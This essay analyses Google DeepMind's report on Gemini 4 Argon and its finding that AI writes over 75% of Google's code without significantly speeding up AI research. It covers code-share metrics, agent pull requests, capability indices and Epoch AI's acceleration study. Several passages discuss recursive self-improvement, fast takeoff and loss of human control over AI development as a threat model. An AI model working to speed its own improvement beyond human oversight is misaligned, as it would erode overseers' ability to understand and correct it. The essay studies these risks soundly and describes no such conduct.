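# Google DeepMind's finding that AI writes most of its code without speeding up its research

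## The Gemini 4 Argon report and the question it asks

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released an AI model called Gemini 4 Argon in the autumn of 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is a long document on the model's risks. Most of it covers what the model might do, or what people might do with it, but about five pages cover whether AI has begun to speed up the laboratory's own work of making AI. Google's first finding is "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and its second is "Some components of AI R&D are getting automated, but humans remain involved".

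AI R&D is the research and engineering work that produces new AI models. End-to-end acceleration is a rise in the speed of that whole process, from idea to better model, as opposed to one step of it. In the same pages Google reports that AI writes over 75% of the code, and this is why the first finding surprises people. If machines do three quarters of the writing, one would expect the research to go noticeably faster. Google found that it doesn't. (The word "significant" leaves room for a small effect. Google is not claiming that AI has saved its researchers no time at all.)

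Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September, describing it as a model for coding, office work and cyber defense. Only selected users had access at first. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu announced in a second post that it was available to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. The safety report came out the same day, as did Dragan and Popa's (2026) post *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Reuters, in a story excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), described the company as trying to regain ground on OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays.

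By the usual public measures, it did regain that ground. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Argon 53 points on its index of model ability, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous model of the same class (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). So poor AI probably doesn't explain why Google saw no acceleration. It still could, since a score on public tests is a rough guide to how much a model helps a working researcher.

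### A company's assessment of itself

The report is one of a series that Google publishes under its Frontier Safety Framework, a policy for detecting dangerous capabilities in its models and responding to them. The policy dates from May 2024, and Google revised it twice in 2025. An earlier report in the series, *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), listed four areas where Google thought severe risk most likely: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and machine learning R&D, another name for AI R&D. The Argon report treats the first three as kinds of misuse. It puts machine learning R&D under "Loss of Control", in the same chapter as its assessment of the model's alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its makers intend.

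For its AI R&D findings, Google examined its own laboratory using internal data and decided for itself what would count as significant. Some coverage calls the report an audit, which is inaccurate because an auditor comes from outside. The chapters on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation each have a section headed "Independent External Safety Testing", but the pages on AI R&D do not.

A case at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gives some idea of how much that should bother a reader. Anthropic wrote its own assessment of the risks from automated R&D in August 2026. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, then reviewed it with access to a private version and a good deal of other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought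 it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Informed people can look at much the same evidence and disagree on this kind of judgment without either side hiding anything.

Outside review can still leave the public without the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact what METR published, and the companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared without a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, a skeptic about runaway AI progress, calls this redaction irresponsible. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) treats OpenAI as the standard for releasing internal data and credits Google with starting to follow. Readers can dispute the numbers Google released, but they have to take its word for how it gathered them.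 An outside group has seen Anthropic's evidence, most of which the public has not.

### What AI research consists of

It's hard to think about the speed of AI research without knowing roughly what researchers do. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn more if its training text contained fewer near-identical pages. Turning that suspicion into a better model takes roughly six steps.

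1. **Choosing the question.** A laboratory always has more ideas than it can test. Someone has to judge that duplicate pages deserve the effort more than forty other suspicions do.
2. **Designing the experiment.** The researcher might train one small model on the original text and another on a cleaned version. How small can the models be before the result stops carrying over to big ones? What has to stay the same between them, and which test would reveal a difference?
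3. **Writing the code.** One program finds the near-identical pages, another starts the training, and a third scores the two models.
4. **Running it.** Training needs specialized chips, which are expensive and scarce even at the richest companies. The experiment waits its turn, and then the training takes as long as it takes.
5. **Reading the result.** Say the model with the cleaned text scores slightly higher. Perhaps the duplicates were the cause. It could also be a bug, or luck in the random numbers from which training starts.
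6. **Deciding what comes next.** The researcher can repeat the test at a larger scale, drop the idea, or propose the change for the company's next big model, where it has to work alongside everyone else's changes.

The 75% figure measures only who wrote the code. Other steps in the research also involve some code, since graphing a result takes a short program and the chips run on software that engineers maintain. Even in those steps, the figure doesn't show who chose the question or whether anyone drew the right conclusion from the answer.

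End-to-end acceleration means speeding up the whole research cycle, which a laboratory repeats many times before it releases a new model. Most cycles end with a dropped idea. A laboratory could therefore speed up by completing each cycle faster or by wasting fewer of them, and writing code faster mainly helps with the first.

### Why a laboratory would check

The worry behind these pages is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same faster. Suppose a laboratory takes twelve months to produce a new generation of its model, and each generation halves the time the next one needs. The waits are then twelve months, six months, three months, six weeks and so on, and the whole endless series fits within two years. With ordinary progress, AI tools might double the laboratory's pace once and help no further, so the waits would be twelve months,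 then six months for every later generation. The laboratory would be faster than before, but it wouldn't keep accelerating, because later models would add no further speed-up. Real research, with its queues for chips and failed ideas, would follow neither pattern neatly.

Many people expect something like the first pattern. The blogger Noah Smith described a widespread belief among AI researchers, entrepreneurs and safety people that self-improving AI will lead to a "fast takeoff". He was introducing a guest essay by Naam (2026), *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, which argues the skeptical side. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a similar split. Some observers take the growing use of AI in the leading companies' research as a sign that full automation is coming. They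 fear that progress will accelerate rapidly and that people will be less able to understand and control the resulting systems. Others see this use of AI as an ordinary extension of what software has long done for researchers.

A laboratory has reason to check whether AI is speeding up its research even without settling that dispute. A team that needs three months to test a model for safety can keep up with one new model a year but not with one every six weeks. If AI also does the research, fewer people know how the newest model was made, and they have less time to find out. A general acceleration of research is one of the few warning signs that could appear before these problems become acute, because a self-reinforcing process has to get somewhat faster before it gets much faster.

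This is also why Google reports two findings instead of one. Research could speed up without becoming able to go on without people, and the reverse is also possible. A laboratory might hand every step to machines and still move slowly because it lacked chips, or keep a person in charge of every decision and go twice as fast as before. In October 2026, Google found neither that its research was going faster nor that it could go on without people. That is fairly reassuring about whether a runaway process had already started inside its own laboratory. It is much weaker evidence about 2027, since the runaway series and the other one both start with a twelve-month wait.

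### Code share, researcher uplift and R&D speed-up

Arguments about the Argon report tend to slide between three quantities without anyone noticing.

*Code share* is the fraction of new code that AI wrote. It is the easiest of the three to obtain, because a company can in principle count it from its records, but also the easiest to read too much into. If a programmer keeps writing 100 lines a day and an AI system adds 300 lines of extra tests and small tools that nobody would have bothered with before, code share goes from zero to 75%, even though AI has taken over none of the programmer's old work. If the AI writes everything but the programmer spends as long instructing and checking it as the writing used to take, code share is 100% and no time is saved. Both cases are extreme, and I doubt anyone thinks they describe Google, but we can't rule them out from the percentage alone.

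*Researcher uplift* is the factor by which AI raises what a researcher achieves in a given time. With an uplift of 1.5, a researcher does three weeks' work in two. Uplift is much harder to measure than code share because it compares what the researcher did with what they would have done without AI, and nobody can observe both. It also doesn't have to involve code. If AI spots a flaw in an experiment's design before the experiment uses a week of chip time, it helps the researcher a good deal without changing the code share.

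*R&D speed-up* is the factor by which AI increases the overall pace of AI progress, given the available computing power. It can be much smaller than researcher uplift. If every researcher in a laboratory has an uplift of two, twice as many experiments may end up waiting for the same chips. The definition accounts for computing power because progress also speeds up when a company buys more chips, and that gain isn't due to AI.

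Researchers therefore need to measure the pace of progress and also work out what caused any change in it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The further judgment that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase could be wrong even if the doubling is right.

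In these terms, Google's 75% is a code share, and its first finding is that the R&D speed-up is not clearly above a factor of one. The two are compatible. Researcher uplift lies somewhere between them, and one can't calculate it from them.

Another figure from the same day is easy to confuse with both code share and uplift. When Google opened Argon to the public, it said that teams using the model in Antigravity, its coding tool, had increased "agentic code submissions" by more than 35% while reversing nearly a third fewer changes, according to the Reuters story on Slashdot. These submissions come from coding agents, AI systems that carry out many-step programming tasks with little human input. The 35% sounds more like uplift than a code share, since it leaves out the code that people wrote themselves, and the drop in reversed changes is some evidence that the extra code wasn't junk. But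 the number would also rise if people merely handed agents work they used to do by hand, and it doesn't cover the later work of running the experiment and interpreting the result.

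## How much of the code AI writes

Google had been announcing how much of its new code AI writes for two years before the Argon report came out. In October 2024, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, told investors that AI was generating more than a quarter of the company's new code, as AleksandarK reported in *AI Contributes to 25% of Google's New Code, CEO Sundar Pichai Confirms*. The share had reached 50% by the fall of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. On 22 April 2026, Pichai announced that it had reached 75%. All of these figures are for code that engineers reviewed and approved, so they presumably exclude suggestions that programmers rejected.

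The "over 75%" in the Argon report closely resembles the April number from six months earlier. The two may or may not be the same number, and how much the Argon figure has to do with AI research depends on whether they are.

### Whose code it covers

EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) states that both the April figure and the earlier 50% cover new code across the whole company. Most of Google's engineers work on search, advertising, maps, phones and other products, not on making AI models. If the Argon figure comes from the same company-wide count, it mainly describes those engineers' code. A laboratory's share could be much higher than the rest of the company's, because its staff try new tools first, or lower, because experimental code has fewer familiar patterns to copy. If the Argon figure covers only Google DeepMind's code, it bears directly on AI R&D.

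The phrase "over 75% of the code" could refer to the laboratory alone or to all of Google, and the wording is too ambiguous to rely on either reading. The timing weakly suggests that the figure isn't a new company-wide count. The company-wide share rose from 50% to 75% in roughly half a year. If it had kept rising at a similar pace, a new count in October would have been well above 75%, and "over 75%" would be an odd way to describe it. Google may have counted the laboratory separately, or it may have reused the April number.

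The share also doesn't measure what Argon can do, because the model was brand new and older ones probably wrote much of the code. Some of the AI-written code may not come from Google's models at all. Business Insider reported that some Google DeepMind employees are allowed to use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and The Decoder suggests the likely reason is that Google had no real alternative yet.

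### What counts as written by AI

Suppose a programmer types the first line of a ten-line function, accepts an autocompletion tool's suggestion for the other nine, and then rewrites two of those. How much of the function did AI write?

AI's share of the function is 90% if the company counts lines when the programmer accepts them, and 70% if it counts lines in the finished function and credits the two rewritten ones to the programmer. Counting characters instead would give a different number, depending on the lengths of the lines. A company could also count whole changes, which gives 100% if one AI-written line is enough for a change to count as AI's, and zero if AI has to have written every line. A company could honestly use any of these methods, but they measure different things, and headline figures rarely come with an explanation of the method.

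In June 2024, two Google engineers, Satish Chandra and Maxim Tabachnyk, published one such method. They divided the number of characters that programmers accepted from AI suggestions by the sum of those characters and the ones programmers typed by hand. By that measure, AI accounted for 50% of the code. Four months later, Pichai told investors the share was a little over 25%. AI use at Google surely didn't halve in those four months, so the twofold difference must come from what each figure counts.

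The company-wide series probably includes autocompletion, at least in its earlier years. In April 2025, when the share was above 30%, Pichai described it to investors as code for which people had accepted solutions that AI suggested. That description would cover the end of a line filled in by an autocompletion tool as well as a whole task handed over to AI. It leaves unclear how Google counts a suggestion that someone accepts and then edits. Google may also have changed its method since then, as its tools changed. If so, part of the rise from 25% to 75% comes from the change in method.

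Figures from outside Google are no easier to compare. EconoTimes reports that the code-checking company Sonar surveyed 1,149 people who write code or manage those who do. On average, they estimated that AI "generated or significantly assisted" 42% of code in 2025. That wording seems broader than Google's, which should raise the number. But the respondents were estimating from memory and worked at many different companies, so Google's 50% figure from that fall doesn't show that the company was eight points ahead of the industry.

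The Argon figure probably uses a broad measure, counting approved code that AI wrote with a good deal of human direction and some human editing. This is an inference from Google's earlier statements about its company-wide share. A narrower definition would make the 75% more impressive.

### Pull requests from autonomous agents

The number is much smaller by a stricter measure, the fraction of pull requests that an AI agent produced on its own. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that someone reviews before it joins the shared code, and programmers at most companies submit their work this way. Dean Lee, in an essay about the Argon report from October 2026, gives the fraction as 7.5% in April and 11.9% in September.

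AI wrote over 75% of the code, and agents produced about 12% of the pull requests. Both can be true if AI also wrote much of the code in the pull requests that people submitted. Suppose there are 100 pull requests of 100 lines each, 12 of them from agents. If AI wrote 75% of the code, it wrote 7,500 of the 10,000 lines. The agents' pull requests contain 1,200 of those lines, so the other 6,300 are among the 8,800 lines that people submitted. In this example, AI wrote about 72% of the code in the average pull request submitted by a person.

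Agents might produce longer pull requests than people do. If theirs were three times as long on average, AI would still have written about 65% of the code in the rest. For agents to account for the whole 75%, with people typing all the other code by hand, their pull requests would have to be 22 times as long on average, which is hard to believe. So if the two figures cover roughly the same code, most of Google's AI-written code arrives in pull requests that a person put together.

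For example, a researcher might ask an AI tool for a program that compares two training runs. The first version reads the wrong file, so the researcher asks for a fix. The researcher then changes a few lines of the second version, runs it, sees that one graph makes no sense, asks for another fix, and submits the result. AI may have written 95% of the lines, but the researcher was involved throughout, so the pull request probably doesn't count as an agent's.

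This makes some of the reaction to the April announcement look premature. *Google CEO Says 75% of New Code Is AI-Generated* took the figure as a sign that AI had gone from "autocomplete" to the main means of producing code at Google, and cited Pichai's description of the new workflow as "truly agentic". But agents produced only 7.5% of pull requests that month. If Lee's figure is for the laboratory alone, the rest of Google could have been further along, though it would be strange if the people who build the agents were far behind everyone else in using them.

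The agent share is probably the better number to watch from here on. A code share of 75% can't rise by more than a third, whereas the agent share grew by almost 60% in five months. If it kept growing at that rate, agents would produce half of all pull requests by around the end of 2027. (Two data points are a poor basis for a forecast, and the easiest tasks may well go to agents first.)

GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, reports a far higher number. More than 40% of its pull requests in September 2026 started from an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). This doesn't show that Google lags behind hobbyists and startups, because "started from an agent's first draft" is a looser condition than "produced by an autonomous agent", and a person may rewrite most of a first draft. GitHub also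 hosts everything from student exercises to operating systems, and it's much easier to let an agent work freely on a small new project than on code that a large company depends on.

### The claim that 88% of agents' changes need instruction

Lee also writes that 88% of agent-generated changes need human instruction, but this may well be a misreading. If agents produced 11.9% of all pull requests, people produced the other 88.1%. It seems likely that this share was mistakenly applied to the agents' own changes.

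The two versions imply very different levels of agent autonomy. Out of 1,000 pull requests, agents produced 119. If 88% of those needed human instruction, agents produced only about 14 without it, and Google's researchers still guide the agents in almost all of their work. If the 88% refers to the pull requests that people submitted, agents produced all 119 without human instruction.

The claim is also odd if taken literally, because nearly all work by agents begins with an instruction. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) describes a typical case in which a developer types a short request and walks away while the agent writes the code. If 88% of agents' changes needed instruction, nobody would have asked for the other 12%. That could happen where one program assigns work to another, but 12% would be a surprisingly high fraction.

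A more charitable reading is that "agent-generated changes" loosely meant all pull requests containing some AI-written code, which by now is probably nearly every pull request at Google. It would then be roughly right that a person directed the work on 88% of them. But this figure would just be 100% minus the 11.9%, so it would add no new information. On either reading, the 88% is not evidence about how often agents get stuck without help.

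### Why a share doesn't fix the amount of code

Even with a perfect definition of AI-written code, the 75% figure wouldn't measure how much code Google produces, because the share rises when AI writes more or when people write less.

Suppose a team wrote 100 lines a day before it had any AI tools, and AI now writes 75% of its code. Whatever the people still write is a quarter of the total, so the total is four times whatever they write. The same share is then compatible with all of these days:

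| Lines people write | Lines AI writes | Total | Compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 400 | four times as much |
| 50 | 150 | 200 | twice as much |
| 25 | 75 | 100 | unchanged |
| 10 | 30 | 40 | less than half |

In the third row, AI writes three quarters of the code and the team produces as much code as before. The people may have spent the time they saved thinking about experiments or checking the AI's work, or they may have worked shorter hours. A team could end up in the bottom row if it moved most of its people to other work. If people write a fraction *h* of the code they used to and AI's share is *s*, the total is *h* / (1 − *s*) times the old one. Google has published *s*, but nobody can work out the total without *h*.

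The same arithmetic applies to Google's history. The rise in AI's share from 50% to 75% was a bigger change than the rise from 25% to 50%. For every 100 lines that people wrote, AI wrote about 33 in October 2024, 100 in the fall of 2025 and 300 in April 2026. If Google's engineers wrote as much by hand throughout, the company's total output of code tripled in eighteen months, with most of the growth in the last six. If the total stayed the same, the amount they wrote by hand fell by two thirds. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since programmers who can get a decent draft in seconds have little reason to type as much as before.

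GitHub's data allow a rough estimate of the missing number. EconoTimes reports that agents started 110 million pull requests in September, roughly six times as many as in March, which puts the March count at about 18 million. Since that was 17% of the total, people must have started around 90 million that month. In September the agents' share was a little over 40%, which leaves about 150 million for people. So people started more pull requests too, as well as the agents. This doesn't measure how much more each person got done, because many of people's pull requests probably contain AI-written code and GitHub keeps attracting new users. By these estimates, the total more than doubled while the agents' share rose by 20-odd points.

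Google DeepMind may not follow the same pattern. If people there submitted as many pull requests in September as in April, the rise in the agents' share from 7.5% to 11.9% means that agents submitted two thirds more. But the total would have grown by only 5%, because agents submitted so few of the pull requests in April.

In June 2025 Pichai told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI was writing a little over 30% of Google's code and had made the company's engineering about 10% faster. He called engineering speed the most important metric, and said it was hard to measure. If engineers had kept writing as much code by hand as before, a 30% share would have meant about 43% more code in total. So either they were writing less by hand, or the extra code didn't get projects finished much sooner. Both are plausible. Google's share has more than doubled since then, so the 10% estimate is out of date.

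The share of code that AI writes also depends on how much code each task involves, which has little to do with how important the task is. Along with the April figure, Google described a complex migration, which means moving existing software onto a new system, that agents and engineers together completed six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier. The Decoder cites this as a sign of progress, and the gain is real, but a migration can mean rewriting thousands of files in much the same way. A few such projects could raise a company's AI share by several points, while a researcher who spends a week finding the one wrong line in a training program barely affects it. AI also tends to write wordier code than people do, which inflates the share further.

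*The 50% Question* (2026), a commentary on Google's earlier figure, calls the 50% "an input metric" and asks for output metrics instead, such as whether a company is piling up messy code that it will have to fix later. It also argues that Google would hardly publicize the share unless it was already seeing faster releases and steady quality. But in October, Google published a still higher share in the same few pages as its finding that research had not sped up significantly, so it is evidently willing to announce a code share without a matching gain, at least in research.

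*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools and found a similar pattern, with gains in coding productivity only partly turning into more software. Anthropic has reported how much its code output grew instead of the share AI writes. The eightfold increase at least rules out the rows of the table where output didn't grow. The most useful addition to Google's 75% figure would be the number of lines its researchers write themselves now and the number they wrote two years ago.

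## How the speed of research was measured

Google measured the speed of its research by how quickly its models improved, since even a perfect count of code wouldn't show whether anyone was finding better models faster. If AI were speeding up the research a good deal, better models should arrive sooner. Google scores models on its General Capability Index (GCI), a single number built from many test results, and tracks it over time. Lee's essay on the Argon report describes a steady climb in the GCI since late 2024.

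A steady climb in the index is some evidence that research did not speed up. The strength of that evidence depends on how precisely the index measures ability and on what else changed at Google in those two years.

### From 92 benchmarks to one score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a way of scoring them. Once models get 97% on a math test, a better model can't score much higher, so laboratories move on to harder tests. Scores from 2024 and 2026 then come from different tests and aren't directly comparable. But some models took both the old and new tests, and an index uses their scores on both to put every model on one scale.

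Google's index takes in the results of 123 models on 92 benchmarks and gives each model one score. The usual way to build such an index starts from a formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a* × (*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is the benchmark's slope, meaning how sharply scores rise with ability. The formula gives an S-shaped logistic curve, which exam designers have long used to compare students who took different tests.

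A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1.5, models with abilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4 should score 18%, 50%, 82% and 95%. Raising ability from 2 to 3 adds 32 percentage points, but raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 13, because few unsolved tasks remain.

Nobody knows the abilities, difficulties and slopes beforehand. A computer estimates them all together:

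1. It starts with guesses for 307 numbers: an ability for each of the 123 models, and a difficulty and a slope for each of the 92 benchmarks.
2. It uses the formula to work out what each model should have scored on each benchmark it took. A complete table would have 11,316 results, but much of it is presumably empty, since few people bother to run a 2024 model on every test from 2026.
3. It compares these scores with the real ones and adjusts the 307 numbers to shrink the differences, until no further adjustment helps.
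4. Someone chooses the zero and the unit of the scale. The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 100 to all of them would change no expected score.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes an index of this kind that uses a logistic curve for each benchmark. Whether Google's index uses the same formula is unconfirmed. The formula is probably similar, because Google's index also turns results from many models and benchmarks into one score per model. But Google could have chosen a different curve or given some benchmarks more weight, and either choice could change the shape of the trend.

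### Argon's place on the trend

By Lee's account, Google's models rose from about 0.5 in late 2024 to 2.9 for Gemini 3.8 Flash in September 2026, or roughly 0.1 points a month. If Google does use the logistic formula, that rise would take a model from 50% to 92% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 0.5 and a slope of 1. "No acceleration" means that this already fast pace held steady.

Epoch AI's index provides an outside check on part of this trend. Epoch AI gives the September 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132.7. The later scores come from its model pages *Gemini 2.5 Pro (Jun 2025)*, *Gemini 3 Pro* and *Gemini 3.1 Pro*. The last column is calculated from the scores and the release dates.

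| Google model | Released | Epoch AI's score | Points a month since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 132.7 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 145 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 156 | 1.0 |

This measure uses different units from Google's index, but it also shows Google progressing steadily. If anything, progress was slightly slower at the end, though a gap of three rounded points over three months is too small to be strong evidence of a slowdown. So the straight line in Google's index probably isn't just a result of how Google built it, at least up to February.

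Argon scored about 3.3, slightly above the trend value of about 3.0. At 0.1 points a month, that puts it roughly three months ahead of the trend. According to Lee, the Argon report attributes this lead to more computing power and investment.

Some of Argon's lead over the trend may just be due to its being larger than the Flash models that preceded it. A bigger model usually scores higher than a small one made with the same methods. Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to Google's line of smaller, cheaper models, and Artificial Analysis notes that Argon was the company's first proprietary model above that class in more than seven months.

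Outside Google, the writer Benjamin Todd reasoned the same way about Anthropic's Mythos model, which also came out ahead of trend on some measures earlier in 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the two most likely causes seemed to be a fluke and an unusually large increase in the computing power used for training. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested a model about five times the size. A company can't keep multiplying its computing power at that rate, so a jump like that brings forward progress that would otherwise have come later. Google was also catching up with its rivals, and Todd pointed out that Anthropic, which had been behind on Epoch AI's index, might simply have done the same.

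Under Google's explanation, a model on the trend is evidence of no acceleration and a model above it is evidence of more computing power, so it's hard to see what score would have counted as evidence that AI was speeding up the research. To support this explanation, Google would have to show how much extra computing power went into Argon and how many points that much power normally adds.

### How large a speed-up would show

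Suppose that AI made Google's research 50% faster at the start of April 2026, raising the pace from 0.10 to 0.15 points a month. By the start of October, the extra 0.05 points a month would have added up to 0.3 points, which is the size of Argon's lead. A substantial acceleration lasting half a year would therefore have put Argon about where it is.

The table gives the number of points by which Google's best model would exceed the old trend after speed-ups of different sizes.

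| Pace of research | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times the old pace | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 2 times | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.20 |

A pace 20% faster would barely show in the trend, even after a year. A doubled pace would have been hard to miss after a year, because it would have put Argon at 4.2 instead of 3.3. Google's released models don't show anything like the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic since October 2025. The trend gives Google good grounds to rule out a large, long-running acceleration, but not a moderate recent one.

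The calculations above treat each score as exact, but each has a margin of error. Epoch AI gives a range of 128.5 to 133.8 for Gemini 1.5 Pro's score of 132.7, which covers almost four months of progress at the pace in the earlier table. Newer models may have narrower ranges, and Google's index uses more benchmarks than the 37 that Todd counted in Epoch AI's, but a three-month lead is not much larger than the likely error in a single score.

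More models make the estimate more precise, because their errors partly cancel out. Suppose Google releases a model every two months, and each is typically 0.15 points above or below the level implied by the pace of research. After six months there are four models, and the standard error of the estimated pace (the typical size of its error) is about 0.034 points a month. A rise of 0.05 is only one and a half times that, and luck alone would produce a change at least that large about one time in seven. After twelve months there are seven models, the standard error has fallen by more than half, to 0.014, and the same rise is easy to distinguish from luck.

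The scores of Google's later models should show whether Argon's lead came from a single burst of spending. The old trend reaches 3.6 in April 2027. If Argon got a one-off boost and Google keeps the gain, Google's best model should score about 3.9 that month. If research has been 50% faster since April 2026, the score should be about 4.2. Repeated bursts of spending could also produce a score of 4.2, so that result would not establish the cause.

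### A straight line while spending doubles

The right baseline for the R&D speed-up is the pace Google's research would have had without AI. The comparison so far has assumed that this pace would have stayed at 0.1 points a month, as before, but it could have been falling.

Google's spending certainly wasn't constant. Its parent company Alphabet spent $91.4 billion on capital investment in 2025 and at first planned $175 billion to $185 billion for 2026, mostly for AI computing, as *Google DeepMind After the Merger* (2026) reports. By November the plan was nearly $205 billion, more than twice the 2025 figure, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Not all of this money pays for research, because the same data centers also run Google's products, and data centers begun in 2026 can't be used to train models until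 later. Even so, Google's researchers almost certainly had much more computing power in 2026 than in 2024.

Spending can double while progress stays on a straight line because, as a rough rule, each doubling of computing power adds about the same amount of ability. A laboratory therefore has to keep doubling its computing power just to maintain its pace. The rest of the progress comes from better methods, which may get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ideas.

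The measured rate of progress could stay the same even if AI were contributing to it. Suppose progress in one year is 1.2 points, half from a doubling of computing power and half from better methods that people found. The next year, computing power doubles again and adds 0.6 points. The researchers have fewer good ideas left and find methods worth only 0.4 points, but AI finds methods worth 0.2. The total is 1.2 points again, so the line on the graph stays straight. Without AI the total would have been 1.0, so AI made progress 20% faster than it would otherwise have been.

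With the same invented numbers, computing power could easily account for Argon's lead. If a doubling adds 0.6 points, a lead of 0.3 takes half a doubling, or about 41% more computing power than usual. That is a small increase when budgets are growing as fast as Alphabet's. So Google's explanation of Argon's lead could well be right, but its inference from the rest of the line is still weak.

Some of AI's contributions are certainly too small to show up in this measure. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which Gemini writes and improves algorithms, sped up one calculation inside Gemini by 23%, which shortened the affected models' training by about 1%, according to the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026). At 0.6 points per doubling, getting 1% more computing from the same chips adds less than 0.01 points, or about three days of ordinary progress. A 1% saving is valuable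 to a company that spends billions on training, but it would take dozens of such improvements to change the trend noticeably.

### Why "linear" depends on the scale

Google's steady progress would be a straight line on a graph of ability but a steeply rising curve on a graph of the odds of success. This is because, in the logistic formula, equal gains in ability multiply the odds by equal amounts. With a slope of 1, every 0.1 points multiplies a model's odds on a given benchmark by about 1.1, and a year's gain of 1.2 points multiplies them by 3.3. Odds of one to one would become 3.3 to one after a year and 11 to one after two.

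Neither graph is wrong, but "no acceleration" on the GCI means only that ability, in the units of that formula, grew by the same amount each month. The models' usefulness to a researcher may not have grown as steadily. A sudden change of pace is less sensitive to the choice of scale, because stretching a graph smoothly can turn a line into a gentle curve but can't create or remove a sharp corner. An abrupt bend in the GCI would therefore be better evidence than a gradual one, but the two look much alike when there are only a handful of noisy scores.

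Argon's improvement over earlier models looks larger on the Artificial Analysis index than on the GCI. Artificial Analysis scored Argon 12 points above Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was in turn 11 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, the large model from February. Argon therefore gained as much over Flash in a few weeks as Flash had gained over the February model in the previous seven months. On the GCI, Argon is 0.4 points above Flash, which is less than the 0.7 points that the trend rises in seven months.

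The choice of benchmarks also matters. Mythos seemed to represent six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, but seemed about on trend in a chart that used Epoch AI's scale. Todd guessed that Anthropic's version included more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's leaned toward hard math. Todd thought coding and agent tasks were better to watch for signs that AI is speeding up AI research. A reader replied that both charts used the same Anthropic data, which someone had converted to Epoch AI's scale to compare Mythos with other companies' models. If the reader is right, the charts differed mainly in which models they compared Mythos with. A model can be well ahead of its own company's trend but only in line with the industry's trend if the company had fallen behind.

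The GCI could therefore depend heavily on the mix of its 92 benchmarks. If AI progress has sped up in programming but not in, say, answering factual questions, an index with many factual tests will show less of the speed-up. Argon's results were uneven in roughly this way. Artificial Analysis found that Argon did much better than Gemini 3.1 Pro on agent tasks but was slightly less accurate on a test of factual knowledge.

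### Epoch AI's search for an acceleration

Six months before the Argon report, Epoch AI had looked for acceleration across the whole industry and found it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published on 16 April, examined four measures of ability:

- its own general index;
- METR's time horizon, the length of task (judged by how long it takes a person) that a model completes half the time;
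- an index made from several math benchmarks;
- an index made from WeirdML, a test in which models write machine learning code for unusual problems.

For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the historical scores. The simplest was a straight line. Others included a line that changes slope at one point, an exponential curve and a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a specific date, as a runaway process would.

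A flexible curve will usually fit old data more closely than a straight line, whether or not it describes a real trend. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each one to the early models only, checked how well it predicted the later ones, then added another model to the early group and repeated the process. It ranked the curves mainly by their error over the following six months. It also checked whether the ranking changed when it left out individual scores or short blocks of them, in case a single lucky score had determined which curve came first.

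Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Overall, two straight lines described those three best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models jumped ahead once and then improved about two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Several other upward-bending curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the exact rate of growth is uncertain. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

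The periods covered largely explain why Google's trend is one straight line and Epoch AI's is two. Epoch AI's data go back to 2023, before reasoning models, which began to appear in 2024. Lee's figures for Google start in late 2024. If the pace rose from, say, 0.04 to 0.10 points a month during 2024, a graph starting at the end of that year would show a steady 0.10. Google's trend could be the second of Epoch AI's two lines.

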